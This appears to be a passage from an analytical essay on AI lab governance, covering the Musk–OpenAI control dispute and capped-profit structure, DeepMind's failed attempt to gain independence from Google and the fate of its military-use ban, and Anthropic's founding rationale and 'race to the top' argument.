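A week later Musk forwarded them a *New York Times* article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman agreed completely and proposed that OpenAI stay a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company making AI and hardware in 2018, and later turn into a government project.

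Musk was worried that China would steal OpenAI's work. This was a good reason to publish less and spend more on security, but not to sell shares, since spies can steal from a company as easily as from a non-profit. Nobody in the published emails explained how a for-profit structure would help. By then the founders already wanted to change course because of the cost of compute, and China gave them another rival to cite.

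On 11 August OpenAI's program beat some of the world's best players at one-on-one Dota 2, a video game. Musk told his colleagues that night that the win was the "triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

### Who would control the company

The founders then negotiated for about six weeks. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and OpenAI, summarised Brockman and Sutskever's position in a late August email that is now in the court record. They could accept Musk having nearly full control for two or three years if he gave the company enough of his time. Their one non-negotiable demand was a firm guarantee that no single person would end up with absolute control of AGI. Musk called this "very annoying" and suggested they start their own company.

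Musk wanted more than half of the equity. According to OpenAI, he also wanted to be chief executive and said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Altman testified in May 2026 that when he asked about succession, Musk answered, "maybe I should pass it to my children" (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). These accounts come from Musk's opponents in court, but Musk put his terms for the board in writing.

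On 13 September Musk proposed that he appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum.

Another of his terms undermined that assurance by requiring the consent of all but one of the directors to add or remove a director. On a board of seven, any two directors could therefore block a new one, and Musk's four appointees could have kept their majority for as long as he liked. He may not have noticed this, since he also wrote that he was very tired and that the plan was only approximately right. Two days later, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

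On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk their letter about an "AGI dictatorship". Musk had argued that their freedom to quit was their greatest power over him. They replied that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI, so their departure would not stop him. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motivation.

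In the letter, they admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. They had not pushed Musk on control because they thought their equity was good enough, "so why worry?" Hansmann's non-distribution constraint is meant to reduce this danger. Both men cared a great deal about the purpose, yet the problem appeared within weeks, before the company had issued them any shares.

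### From a coin offering to Musk's departure

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. They could start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, but he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he would be a fool paying for their start-up. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure, and within two days Brockman and Sutskever said they would continue with it.

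According to OpenAI, Musk had already withheld money during the talks, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs. As a non-profit, OpenAI had no shareholders to answer to, but it was still exposed to pressure from a donor who supplied most of its cash and could threaten to stop.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reports that Musk next asked for two more board seats. He also wanted Brockman and Sutskever to promise that they would stay for some time and that, if they left, they would not recruit OpenAI's staff. They never agreed, partly because they doubted that a non-profit could raise enough money and feared that Musk would start a competitor inside Tesla.

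In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering, a public sale of new digital tokens, to raise $10 billion. According to OpenAI, Musk supported the idea in mid-January. On 21 January Altman told him that members of the safety team had many concerns about it. Ten days later Musk withdrew his support because he thought OpenAI would lose its credibility through the sale. By then his colleagues had also lost their enthusiasm.

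By this time Musk was convinced that OpenAI was losing. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher he had hired to work on AI at Tesla, sent him a count of the papers each institution had submitted to a leading conference. Google had 83, while the top universities had 20 to 30 each. That same day, Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman pointed out that the count was weak evidence because OpenAI did not encourage its researchers to write papers.

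Karpathy made a better argument that night. He suspected that compute was necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient. DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, excluding compute, and might have reached half a billion dollars a year by then. Its parent company, Alphabet, earned about $20 billion a year and could easily pay. Karpathy thought that if OpenAI became a company, building a product from scratch would distract it from research, and investors might push it in the wrong direction. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which he thought could have working self-driving software within two or three years and sell enough cars to pay for AGI research.

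He also warned that OpenAI might be doing harm if it could not seriously compete but kept publishing its research, because Google could copy the ideas and apply them on a larger scale. A lab founded to counterbalance Google would then be helping it "for free". The same objection applies to any lab that is founded as a counterweight but lacks the money to compete.

Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and said he fully agreed. He wrote that Tesla was the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google" (a line Metz and Ghaffary also quote), but that even its chance of becoming a counterweight was small. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. Brockman and Sutskever had already objected in September that Tesla's duty to its shareholders conflicted with OpenAI's mission. Karpathy, who worked for Tesla, could think of no other way to reach Google's scale within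 a decade, but OpenAI later found one by selling shares in its future profits.

Musk left the board on 20 February 2018. OpenAI explained publicly that Tesla's growing work on AI gave him a conflict of interest. In December he told his former colleagues that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, their chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed billions every year or should forget it. OpenAI did go on to raise billions, so its later success does not refute his estimate.

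### The promise to stop competing

Brockman had replied to Musk's January email that the moral high ground was OpenAI's "biggest tool". To keep it, he argued, OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit and take a "better red than dead" attitude to the race. The Cold War slogan meant that life under communism was better than death in a nuclear war. Brockman meant that OpenAI would not risk destroying the world to win a close race, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". In the 2013 race model, this attitude corresponds to an enmity well below 1.

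In April 2018 OpenAI made this attitude a public commitment in its Charter, a short statement of principles. Altman sent Musk the text a week beforehand, and Musk replied that it sounded fine. OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about the last stage of AGI development becoming a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

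If the leading lab believes this promise, it can spend longer on testing without fear that OpenAI will overtake it. OpenAI also has the most to lose from keeping the promise when AGI looks most valuable, so keeping it would show that the lab cared about more than winning. But the wording gave OpenAI several ways to avoid keeping it.

OpenAI would judge whether the other project was careful and had the right values. Its founders had started the lab because they distrusted Google, the only rival clearly ahead of them, so they could have decided that the promise did not cover Google. The two labs would also have to negotiate the details late in the race, when both had the most to lose. No outsider could enforce the promise, and OpenAI had no obligation under it when OpenAI was in front, or when two labs were nearly level and each expected to finish first.

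The trigger works badly when the leading lab is very careful. Suppose a lab could build AGI in one year but wants to spend three more testing it. If success means a finished and tested system, the lab does not have a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so OpenAI could keep competing while the leader needed more time.

OpenAI could hardly have foreseen in detail the circumstances in which it might stop racing, and even a vague promise to stop gave its critics something to hold it to. But the Charter also committed OpenAI to being at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Together, the two commitments meant racing until AGI was near and then possibly stopping.

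The Charter also said publicly that OpenAI was still publishing most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. Sutskever had told Musk the same thing privately in 2016.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise, along with the limit on investors' returns, as a way of giving the company the right incentives. Altman (2026) left it out of the five principles he listed for the company in *Our principles*, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That commits OpenAI to cooperate at times it chooses, but not to withdraw from the race in favor of another developer.

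Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain this change. The Charter stayed on OpenAI's website with its promise intact, while OpenAI (2026) told policymakers in June that the five new principles guide its work. A rival deciding how much time to spend on testing could not safely rely on the Charter's promise. In November, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. In 2018 OpenAI had presented competition near the end of the race as a danger that might require it to withdraw.

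### How the capped-profit company worked

Altman told Zilis in March 2018 that he was working on an investment for four or five large companies, with returns limited to 50 times what they put in. On 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds.

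OpenAI LP was a limited partnership run by the non-profit. Investors and employees were limited partners, who shared in the profits without running the business, and each signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came before their financial interests. OpenAI also wrote that it was willing to merge with another careful lab to avoid a race, even if investors received nothing. The legal documents therefore gave the non-profit's directors a defence if investors objected to a costly decision, but did not require the directors to make such a decision.

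Two rules limited the influence of money on the non-profit's board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, or at most three of the eight directors in March 2019. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts.

These rules did not cover conflicts of interest arising from loyalty or ambition. Altman told Musk in 2022 that he had never held equity in OpenAI. If that was true, the voting rule would have treated him as a disinterested director even though he ran the company.

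The cap applied to each investor separately. Someone who put $10 million into the first round could receive at most $1 billion, and the non-profit would receive anything the stake earned beyond that.

| What a $10 million stake earns | The investor receives | The non-profit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
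| $50 billion | $1 billion | $49 billion |

The non-profit gained nothing from a stake until that stake had earned a hundredfold return, which very few investments do. OpenAI answered that if it succeeded, it expected to create far more value than it would owe to investors and employees, in which case most of the money would go to the non-profit. But if OpenAI became only a very successful software company, investors and employees could receive all the returns on their stakes.

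The cap was also supposed to remove the temptation to take huge risks for unlimited profit. Suppose an investor's $10 million stake would earn $1 billion if OpenAI spent another year testing a system. If OpenAI released it immediately, the stake would have a 50% chance of earning $5 billion and a 50% chance of earning nothing. Without a cap, immediate release is worth $2.5 billion on average, so the investor prefers it. If the payout is capped at $1 billion, immediate release is worth only $500 million on average, and the investor would rather wait.

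But the cap doesn't change investors' incentives when the possible returns are far below it. If waiting would earn an investor $100 million and immediate release offered an even chance of $500 million or nothing, the investor would still prefer to gamble. So in the company's early years, when it was forming its habits, its investors had much the same incentives as the backers of any start-up.

The founders could also change the arrangement, and wrote in the announcement that they "may update our implementation as the world changes". Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, worried that if OpenAI could change from a non-profit into a capped-profit company, it might later raise the cap from 100 times to 1,000 times, or move further towards an ordinary business. The cap had already doubled between Altman's proposal and the launch, and OpenAI abolished it when it reorganised in 2025.

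### Microsoft's billion

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI LP, more than seven times what the non-profit ever raised in donations. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake. Microsoft also had the right to a seat on the non-profit's board but had not used it. OpenAI would not disclose the limit on Microsoft's return. Even a limit of ten times its investment would have let Microsoft collect $10 billion before its stake earned anything for the non-profit.

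Some of the money would probably go back to Microsoft, because OpenAI would now use Microsoft's cloud service as its preferred platform for research. Microsoft also became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Four months earlier, OpenAI had written that it could create the most value by working on new technology rather than commercial products. It had hoped to work out how to make money only after building safe AGI.

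Brockman saw no contradiction. He told Kahn that OpenAI could choose whether to license a technology and would refuse if a licence conflicted with its mission. The licences were meant to pay for AGI. This was a reasonable defence of any one licence, but a lab that relies on licences to fund AGI must also keep producing technology worth licensing.

The deal differed greatly from the founders' original plans. When OpenAI applied for tax exemption, it indicated that it planned no joint ventures with for-profit companies, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. One person interviewed for that report thought the change was acceptable, since the plan for a joint venture might have developed later. Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, was harsher, telling Kahn that anyone who had believed Musk and Altman were creating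 a non-profit for the good of mankind had been fooling themselves.

### Whether donations could have been enough

Altman sent Musk a draft of the 2019 announcement five days before publication. The draft said that OpenAI had created the new company because it had not been able to raise many billions as a non-profit and feared that becoming an ordinary for-profit would mean giving up its mission. The published version left out both reasons and said only that no existing legal structure struck the right balance.

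The non-profit's income grew quickly, from $13.8 million in 2016 to $33.2 million in 2017 and $50.0 million in 2018, according to tax-return figures collected by Civic Intelligence. Its spending rose from $11.2 million to $28.7 million and then $51.5 million over the same years. ProPublica's *Schedule O* shows that a $20 million gift pledged in 2017 arrived only in 2018, so the three-year income total of $97 million is more reliable than the split between those two years.

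DeepMind, which was seeking more independence from Google at the time, had spent more than twenty times as much as OpenAI in 2016, according to Karpathy's figures. But in private notes from November 2017, which OpenAI has since published, Brockman estimated that OpenAI could use at most $150 million in 2018 and wrote that more money would not make it move faster at that point.

Donors might have provided that much. In September 2017 Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions of dollars, while Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions. Transformer reported that the move towards a for-profit had "irked" a potential donor named Holden, presumably Holden Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board and ran Open Philanthropy. He might give more if OpenAI stayed a non-profit, and Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky had made no firm commitment.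 That $100 million and the $50 million OpenAI received in 2018 would together have covered Brockman's upper estimate.

The later years would have been much harder to fund. OpenAI's spending grew by 80% in 2018. At that rate it would have reached almost $1 billion a year by 2023, and the founders expected to need $10 billion for hardware alone. Musk told Brockman that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw that figure. He complained that he had provided 70% of the cash so far, and that some of the people listed on OpenAI's website had given nothing.

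The founders tested the donation route for only about six months, and under poor conditions. In January 2018 Brockman reported that the people he had spoken to had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. Rich people who think they may soon be able to buy a share of AGI have less reason to donate to the lab building it, so the founders' own talk of a for-profit may have reduced donations.

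Even with a longer campaign, donors were very unlikely to pay for a race against Google all the way to AGI. They could probably have paid for a smaller lab that worked on safety and published what it learned. OpenAI rejected this option in the Charter, and its later experience somewhat supports that decision. In 2023 it wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which a small lab would not have had. A small lab would also have had almost no chance of beating Google, but it would have added little to the race and would not have needed a commercial partner.

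Governments were the other possible source of money on this scale. Sutskever had compared AI hardware to a particle accelerator, and governments pay for the largest accelerators because no investor expects a profit from them. NASA and its partners spent about $10 billion on the James Webb Space Telescope, roughly what Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI would cost.

Public funding would have answered the objection to private control, but it would have given a state power over AGI instead. It would also have been slow. The telescope took more than two decades, and Brockman was telling donors that AGI could arrive within ten years. Nobody in the published emails asked a government for money. Brockman's July 2017 plan listed the government project last, with two question marks in place of a date.

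## 2015 to 2021: DeepMind tries to leave Google's control

While OpenAI was looking for money, DeepMind had ample funding from Google but was trying to leave its control. Before the sale, Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he believed this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), he decided he had to sell once large companies began bidding for researchers. Instead of independence, he got the ban on military uses and the oversight board, conditions Facebook had refused.

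### The oversight board's only meeting

The board met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, calls it the "first and only meeting". He lists Musk, Larry Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among those who attended. DeepMind's founders had asked for an independent board of technologists and ethicists, but of the five people he names, two ran Google, one ran DeepMind and none was an ethicist.

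Musk came away thinking the board was worthless. Seven weeks before the meeting, he had agreed to Altman's proposal for a lab to rival Google. When that lab, OpenAI, launched in December, within four months of the meeting, its donors included Musk and Hoffman, who were both supposed to oversee DeepMind's research.

Mallaby's biography of Hassabis recounts that Musk used the meeting to found OpenAI, and the launch would understandably have looked that way to DeepMind. But Altman first suggested the new lab on 25 May, so the plan was older than the meeting if the August date is right. Isaacson puts the meeting before Musk's conversation with President Obama that May, which would leave time for it to have influenced the plan. The August date is more credible because Metz and colleagues give the exact day and spoke to three people who knew about the meeting. If the meeting was in August, Musk's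 conduct was arguably worse than Mallaby describes, because he attended as DeepMind's overseer after agreeing to help build its competitor.

A second meeting with the same members would have meant briefing OpenAI's backers on DeepMind's progress. Google and DeepMind could have found new members, but in 2015 few people took AGI seriously enough to oversee it, and those who did tended to be investing in it or building it.

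### Project Mario

Four days before the board met, Google had announced that it would become one of several companies, each with its own chief executive, under a new parent, Alphabet. This gave DeepMind's founders a possible way to separate from Google while keeping the same source of funding. They spent more than five years trying to get better terms than those in the 2014 contract. Mallaby's book calls the attempt Project Mario.

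By 2016 there was a term sheet, a usually non-binding outline of a deal's main points that comes before the contract. In November 2016 Google's chief legal officer reversed the company's position, and the founders had to look for another arrangement.

DeepMind's founders came up with the idea of a "global interest company". No country has a legal form of that name, though the idea resembles Britain's community interest company, a business that must use its assets for the good of a community. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the founders had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure that non-profits use. They reasoned that such powerful AI "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity", according to passages in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*.

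Many British charities are companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders. The members promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company fails, and its rules normally stop them from taking profits. If DeepMind had taken this form, Alphabet could have been a voting member, but it would have had no shares to sell and no dividends to collect.

Control of AGI would have depended on which powers DeepMind received along with the legal form, not on the form alone. Each of the main powers is weak without the others.

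| Power | What DeepMind could do with it | What Google could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Right to refuse uses | Block a weapons contract, for example | Cut DeepMind's budget, or have another team build the same thing |
| Seats on the board | Influence budgets, hiring and releases | Win votes with the support of outside directors |
| Ownership of the intellectual property | Keep its code and trained systems if it left | Stop supplying money and computers |

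The planned board would have had nine members: three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside. Google would no longer have had the final say, because a majority required five votes. If DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed, either side would have needed the votes of two outside members to prevail.

This makes the outsiders' neutrality very important. If each outsider is equally likely to side with DeepMind or Alphabet, and they decide independently, DeepMind wins half the disputes. That share falls to a quarter if one outsider always votes with Alphabet, because DeepMind then needs both of the others, and rises to three quarters if one always votes with DeepMind. A single director with a hidden loyalty could therefore change the balance as much as a change in the formal rules, and at least one member of the 2015 board had loyalties elsewhere.

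Hoffman's case shows how hard it was to find a neutral outsider. He pledged $1 billion to the plan for an independent DeepMind, but he had also helped to fund OpenAI, and he joined Microsoft's board in 2017. He would therefore have had a stake in any dispute between DeepMind and Google. This doesn't imply bad faith, since someone who wanted several careful labs to succeed might well support them all.

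His $1 billion pledge gave the founders some bargaining power because it made a threat to leave more believable. But DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, and at that rate the money would have covered about eighteen months of losses. An independent DeepMind would probably have lost more, because its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, which might have stopped buying. The founders would also have had to leave behind any code and patents Google owned.

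### Why Google refused

In 2018 DeepMind's leaders made their case to Alphabet's board in a paper. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, so its directors had to consider whether giving up control of AGI would be good for its shareholders. Page and Sergey Brin held most of the votes and could probably have pushed the plan through if they had wanted it.

The talks continued until April 2021, when Hassabis told staff on a video call that they were over. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) recounts that Google responded that a non-profit structure made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind.

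Google had a strong case for keeping control of DeepMind. It had bought the company for about $650 million, and DeepMind lost about the same amount in 2019 alone. Google's executives had said repeatedly that the company's future lay in AI. So far, DeepMind had given Google modest improvements of unclear financial value, such as longer battery life for Android phones and lower energy use in data centres. The founders had sold DeepMind willingly, and they were now asking Google to keep paying for it while giving up much of what it had bought.

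Independence from Google might not have made the world safer. Google would still have had Google Brain, the research team it merged with DeepMind in 2023, so separation could have turned one competitor into two. DeepMind's founders could answer that rivals would have less reason to fear a lab with a duty to everyone.

The money Google had spent gave it a claim to the profits from DeepMind's research, but that doesn't show that Google alone should decide what to do with AGI. In principle, Google could have kept a licence to every ordinary product and left decisions about AGI to the new board. But ordinary products would have been hard to separate from AGI, because a lab approaches AGI by improving systems that it also sells. At some point the board would have had to declare that a valuable product was now AGI, and Google would have had a strong financial reason to disagree.

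Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would now review DeepMind's research and its uses. This was the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. Executives have an advantage as reviewers because they know the products and can stop them, while outsiders may only be able to advise. DeepMind also had an internal review committee, which played a key part in how it released AlphaFold. Neither body was independent of Google, although the 2014 condition was meant to ensure independence.

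DeepMind's public account was much milder than the reports. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures within Alphabet over the years to support its long-term mission, and that it had "operational autonomy".

### Whether a subsidiary can bind its owner

DeepMind's founders had a signed contract in 2014 and a term sheet in 2016, and neither gave them lasting control. A company that owns all of a subsidiary's shares can normally replace its directors and rewrite its rules. It also controls both sides of any agreement with the subsidiary, so nobody inside the group is likely to enforce that agreement against it. The founders had their own interest in the conditions of the sale, but they would have had to sue their employer to enforce them.

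To bind Google, DeepMind's founders needed someone outside Google with both the right and a reason to enforce the terms. This could have been an independent shareholder or a charity that owned the intellectual property. Their best chance to arrange this was before the sale, when Google wanted DeepMind but did not yet own it. Afterwards, they had little to offer Google except their willingness to stay.

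Hassabis drew a different lesson. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he said, according to a post by Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026). Hassabis wanted to put the energy that had gone into "trustless negotiation" into "creating real trust". On this view, an AI scientist whom Google's leaders trust can influence them every week, while a board with formal powers might meet rarely and use them once, after relations have broken down.

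The experience of 2015 partly supports him, since DeepMind had a formal oversight board that achieved nothing. Trust also gave Hassabis wider influence, because he ran the combined lab after the 2023 merger. But the board's members had conflicts of interest and it failed after one meeting, so it was a poor test of whether a well-designed board could work. Outsiders also have difficulty checking influence that rests on trust, because nobody can see which decisions would have gone differently without it.

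### What happened to the ban on military use

The ban on military use is a clearer test than AGI, because nobody had to decide anything about AGI in those years. In 2018, after staff protested against a defence contract called Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. That year Hassabis, Google's Jeff Dean and DeepMind also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

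In February 2025, eleven years after buying DeepMind, Google removed its own pledge not to do such work. Hassabis co-wrote the post that explained the change. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, the post gave "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as the reason.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that more than 580 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider. Kirsch called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals, while Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

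Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, had spent months trying to prevent the deal. More than 250 colleagues signed his petition to Dean, and he proposed a body to review military uses. When he wrote to Hassabis, Hassabis told him to send the proposal to two senior policy staff. Google signed the deal before they acted on it. Turner resigned in June. In Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*, he calls DeepMind "an experiment in responsible corporate governance" that had finally failed.

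Hassabis maintains that "nothing's changed about our principles". Google might also argue that the 2014 condition covered DeepMind's own technology and that Gemini belongs to the merged lab, or that permission to use Gemini for any lawful purpose doesn't mean the Pentagon will use it in weapons. These arguments might matter in court, but they are hard to reconcile with the purpose of the condition, which was to keep DeepMind's work away from the military even when its owner wanted otherwise. Mowshowitz would have found it easier to forgive Hassabis if he had said that Pichai overruled him.

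Some of the London staff began campaigning for a union in May, partly to regain influence over such decisions. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. A recognised union would have legal rights that DeepMind's founders never secured, although those rights would mainly cover pay and working conditions.

### After Hassabis

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the lab day to day and reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture" now that AGI felt close.

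Engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence and that power was moving to California. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy. Hassabis does not seem to have lost a power struggle. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a report that nobody forced him out and that he had handed over daily management about a year earlier. Still, a strategy that relies on personal trust weakens when the trusted person steps back, and any autonomy Kavukcuoglu has depends on Pichai's continued agreement.

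Dean left Google the same day to start Discovery Loop, an independent public benefit corporation, with several senior colleagues. He told *The New York Times* that the company might make decisions that were not in its financial interest. Google will invest in the company and supply its computing power. DeepMind's founders had wanted a similar relationship with Google, but Dean's company is new, so Google did not have to give up a lab it already owned.

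## 2021 to 2026: Anthropic's case for a careful company among the leaders

The researchers who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 could build safeguards into the company while they still owned it, whereas DeepMind's founders spent years trying to add them after selling theirs. Anthropic's founders also hoped that a successful careful lab would change how every other lab behaved, while Altman and Musk had wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first.

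### Why the founders left OpenAI

All seven founders had worked at OpenAI, and several had done the research that made it a leading lab. Dario Amodei ran its research. Tom Brown was lead author on the paper introducing GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI announced in 2020. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had shown earlier that year that language models improve predictably with more compute and data. Chris Olah studied the inner workings of neural networks, Daniela Amodei oversaw safety and policy, and Jack Clark was policy director.

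OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure in December 2020 in friendly terms. It expected him and a handful of colleagues to start a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Six years later Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in one quarter, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that the group had believed models would keep getting better with more compute, with almost no end in sight, but that scale would not give a model good values, so somebody had to work on those separately. On Lex Fridman's podcast a year later, he denied that they had left over Microsoft's investment or because they opposed selling products. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision of how to run a lab, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

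Sutskever also remembered a power struggle. Under oath in October 2025, he recalled writing that Altman had failed to take a firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired. This is compatible with Amodei's account, because someone who thinks a lab's leaders will decide how AGI turns out has a principled reason to want to be one of them, as Musk had in 2017. But it means that Anthropic grew out of a dispute over who should lead as well as what a careful lab should do.

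### Why they chose a company

OpenAI had started as a charity and needed investors within four years. Anthropic's founders had watched this happen and chose not to start as a charity. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, describes the choice of a Delaware public benefit corporation as the company's first step.

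Unlike a charity, a PBC can sell shares, and Anthropic quickly found buyers. In May 2021 it raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had debated AI risk with Karnofsky ten years earlier. That was almost as much as OpenAI's non-profit ever received in donations. A year later Anthropic raised another $580 million, most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Tallinn and Bankman-Fried both gave money to charities concerned with AI risk, but they funded Anthropic by buying shares. In 2018 Brockman had also found that the rich people he spoke to were much keener to invest in OpenAI than to donate to it.

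Unlike a donation to a charity, though, shares in a company can be resold, and the company cannot choose who ends up with them. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the people winding it up sold its stake in Anthropic in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, much of it to an Abu Dhabi fund.

The founders could also become very rich, which the non-distribution constraint would have prevented. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At the closing price on 20 November 2026, each founder's shares were worth about $21 billion. They have pledged to give away 80%, which would leave each with more than $4 billion. The company has also put about 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same price, into its own Public Benefit Fund.

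### The argument for competing

Anthropic published its reasoning in March 2023 in *Core Views on AI Safety*, and Amodei has restated it several times since. It starts from the claim that powerful AI will arrive whether or not Anthropic builds it. In a passage that kouteiheika quotes in an online comment, the company calls its position "a calculated bet" that having safety-focused labs at the frontier is better than leaving it to less careful developers.

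Altman gave Musk no argument for this claim in 2015. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for rejecting a halt. He argues that stopping is infeasible because many actors, including authoritarian states, can build the technology, and undesirable because AI could cure diseases and relieve poverty. His own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Given the second reason, Amodei would want someone to build AI even if the world could agree to stop, so proving that a halt is possible would answer only the first.

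The next step in Anthropic's case is that safety research needs the best models. Some dangers, such as a model deceiving its testers, appear only once a model is capable enough. Some remedies also need a capable model, such as one that can criticise its own answers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares the safety research possible on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

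This shows that safety researchers need access to leading models, but not that they have to own the lab. Outsiders can study any model that a lab opens to them, though their access depends on the lab's goodwill, and the lab can keep its newest models to itself. These limits are a stronger reason for some safety researchers to work inside leading labs than to found another.

Leading models also cost too much to train without customers or investors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by the time Anthropic listed its shares, it had promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure.

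The last step, which Amodei calls the "race to the top", sets Anthropic apart. He argues that if a lab with good safety practices also succeeds commercially, its rivals will adopt those practices. They can use the safety techniques it publishes, they have to compete with it for staff and customers, and its published risk assessments help the public and legislators judge other labs. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he writes, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or companies, so this is hard to check.

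### How it differs from the counterweight argument

Amodei says explicitly that a race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Anthropic could in principle lose and still make the world safer if the winner had learned from it, whereas OpenAI's founders needed at least a good chance of winning for their lab to do any good.

The break-even condition for OpenAI's founding can include this effect. In that condition, p was the new lab's chance of winning, H_rival and H_self were the risks of catastrophe if the rival or the new lab won, and r was the extra risk from racing. Let δ be the amount by which the new lab's example lowers the rival's risk. The lab then makes the world safer if

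p(H_rival − H_self) + (1 − p)δ > r.

In the earlier case, the new lab has a 10% chance of winning, and the risk is 30% if the rival wins and 10% if the new lab wins. Without copying by the rival, founding the lab lowers the overall risk only if racing adds less than two percentage points. If the new lab's example cuts the rival's risk from 30% to 25%, that limit rises to 6.5 points. Even a lab with no chance of winning would be worth founding if its example reduced the rival's risk (δ) by more than racing added (r).

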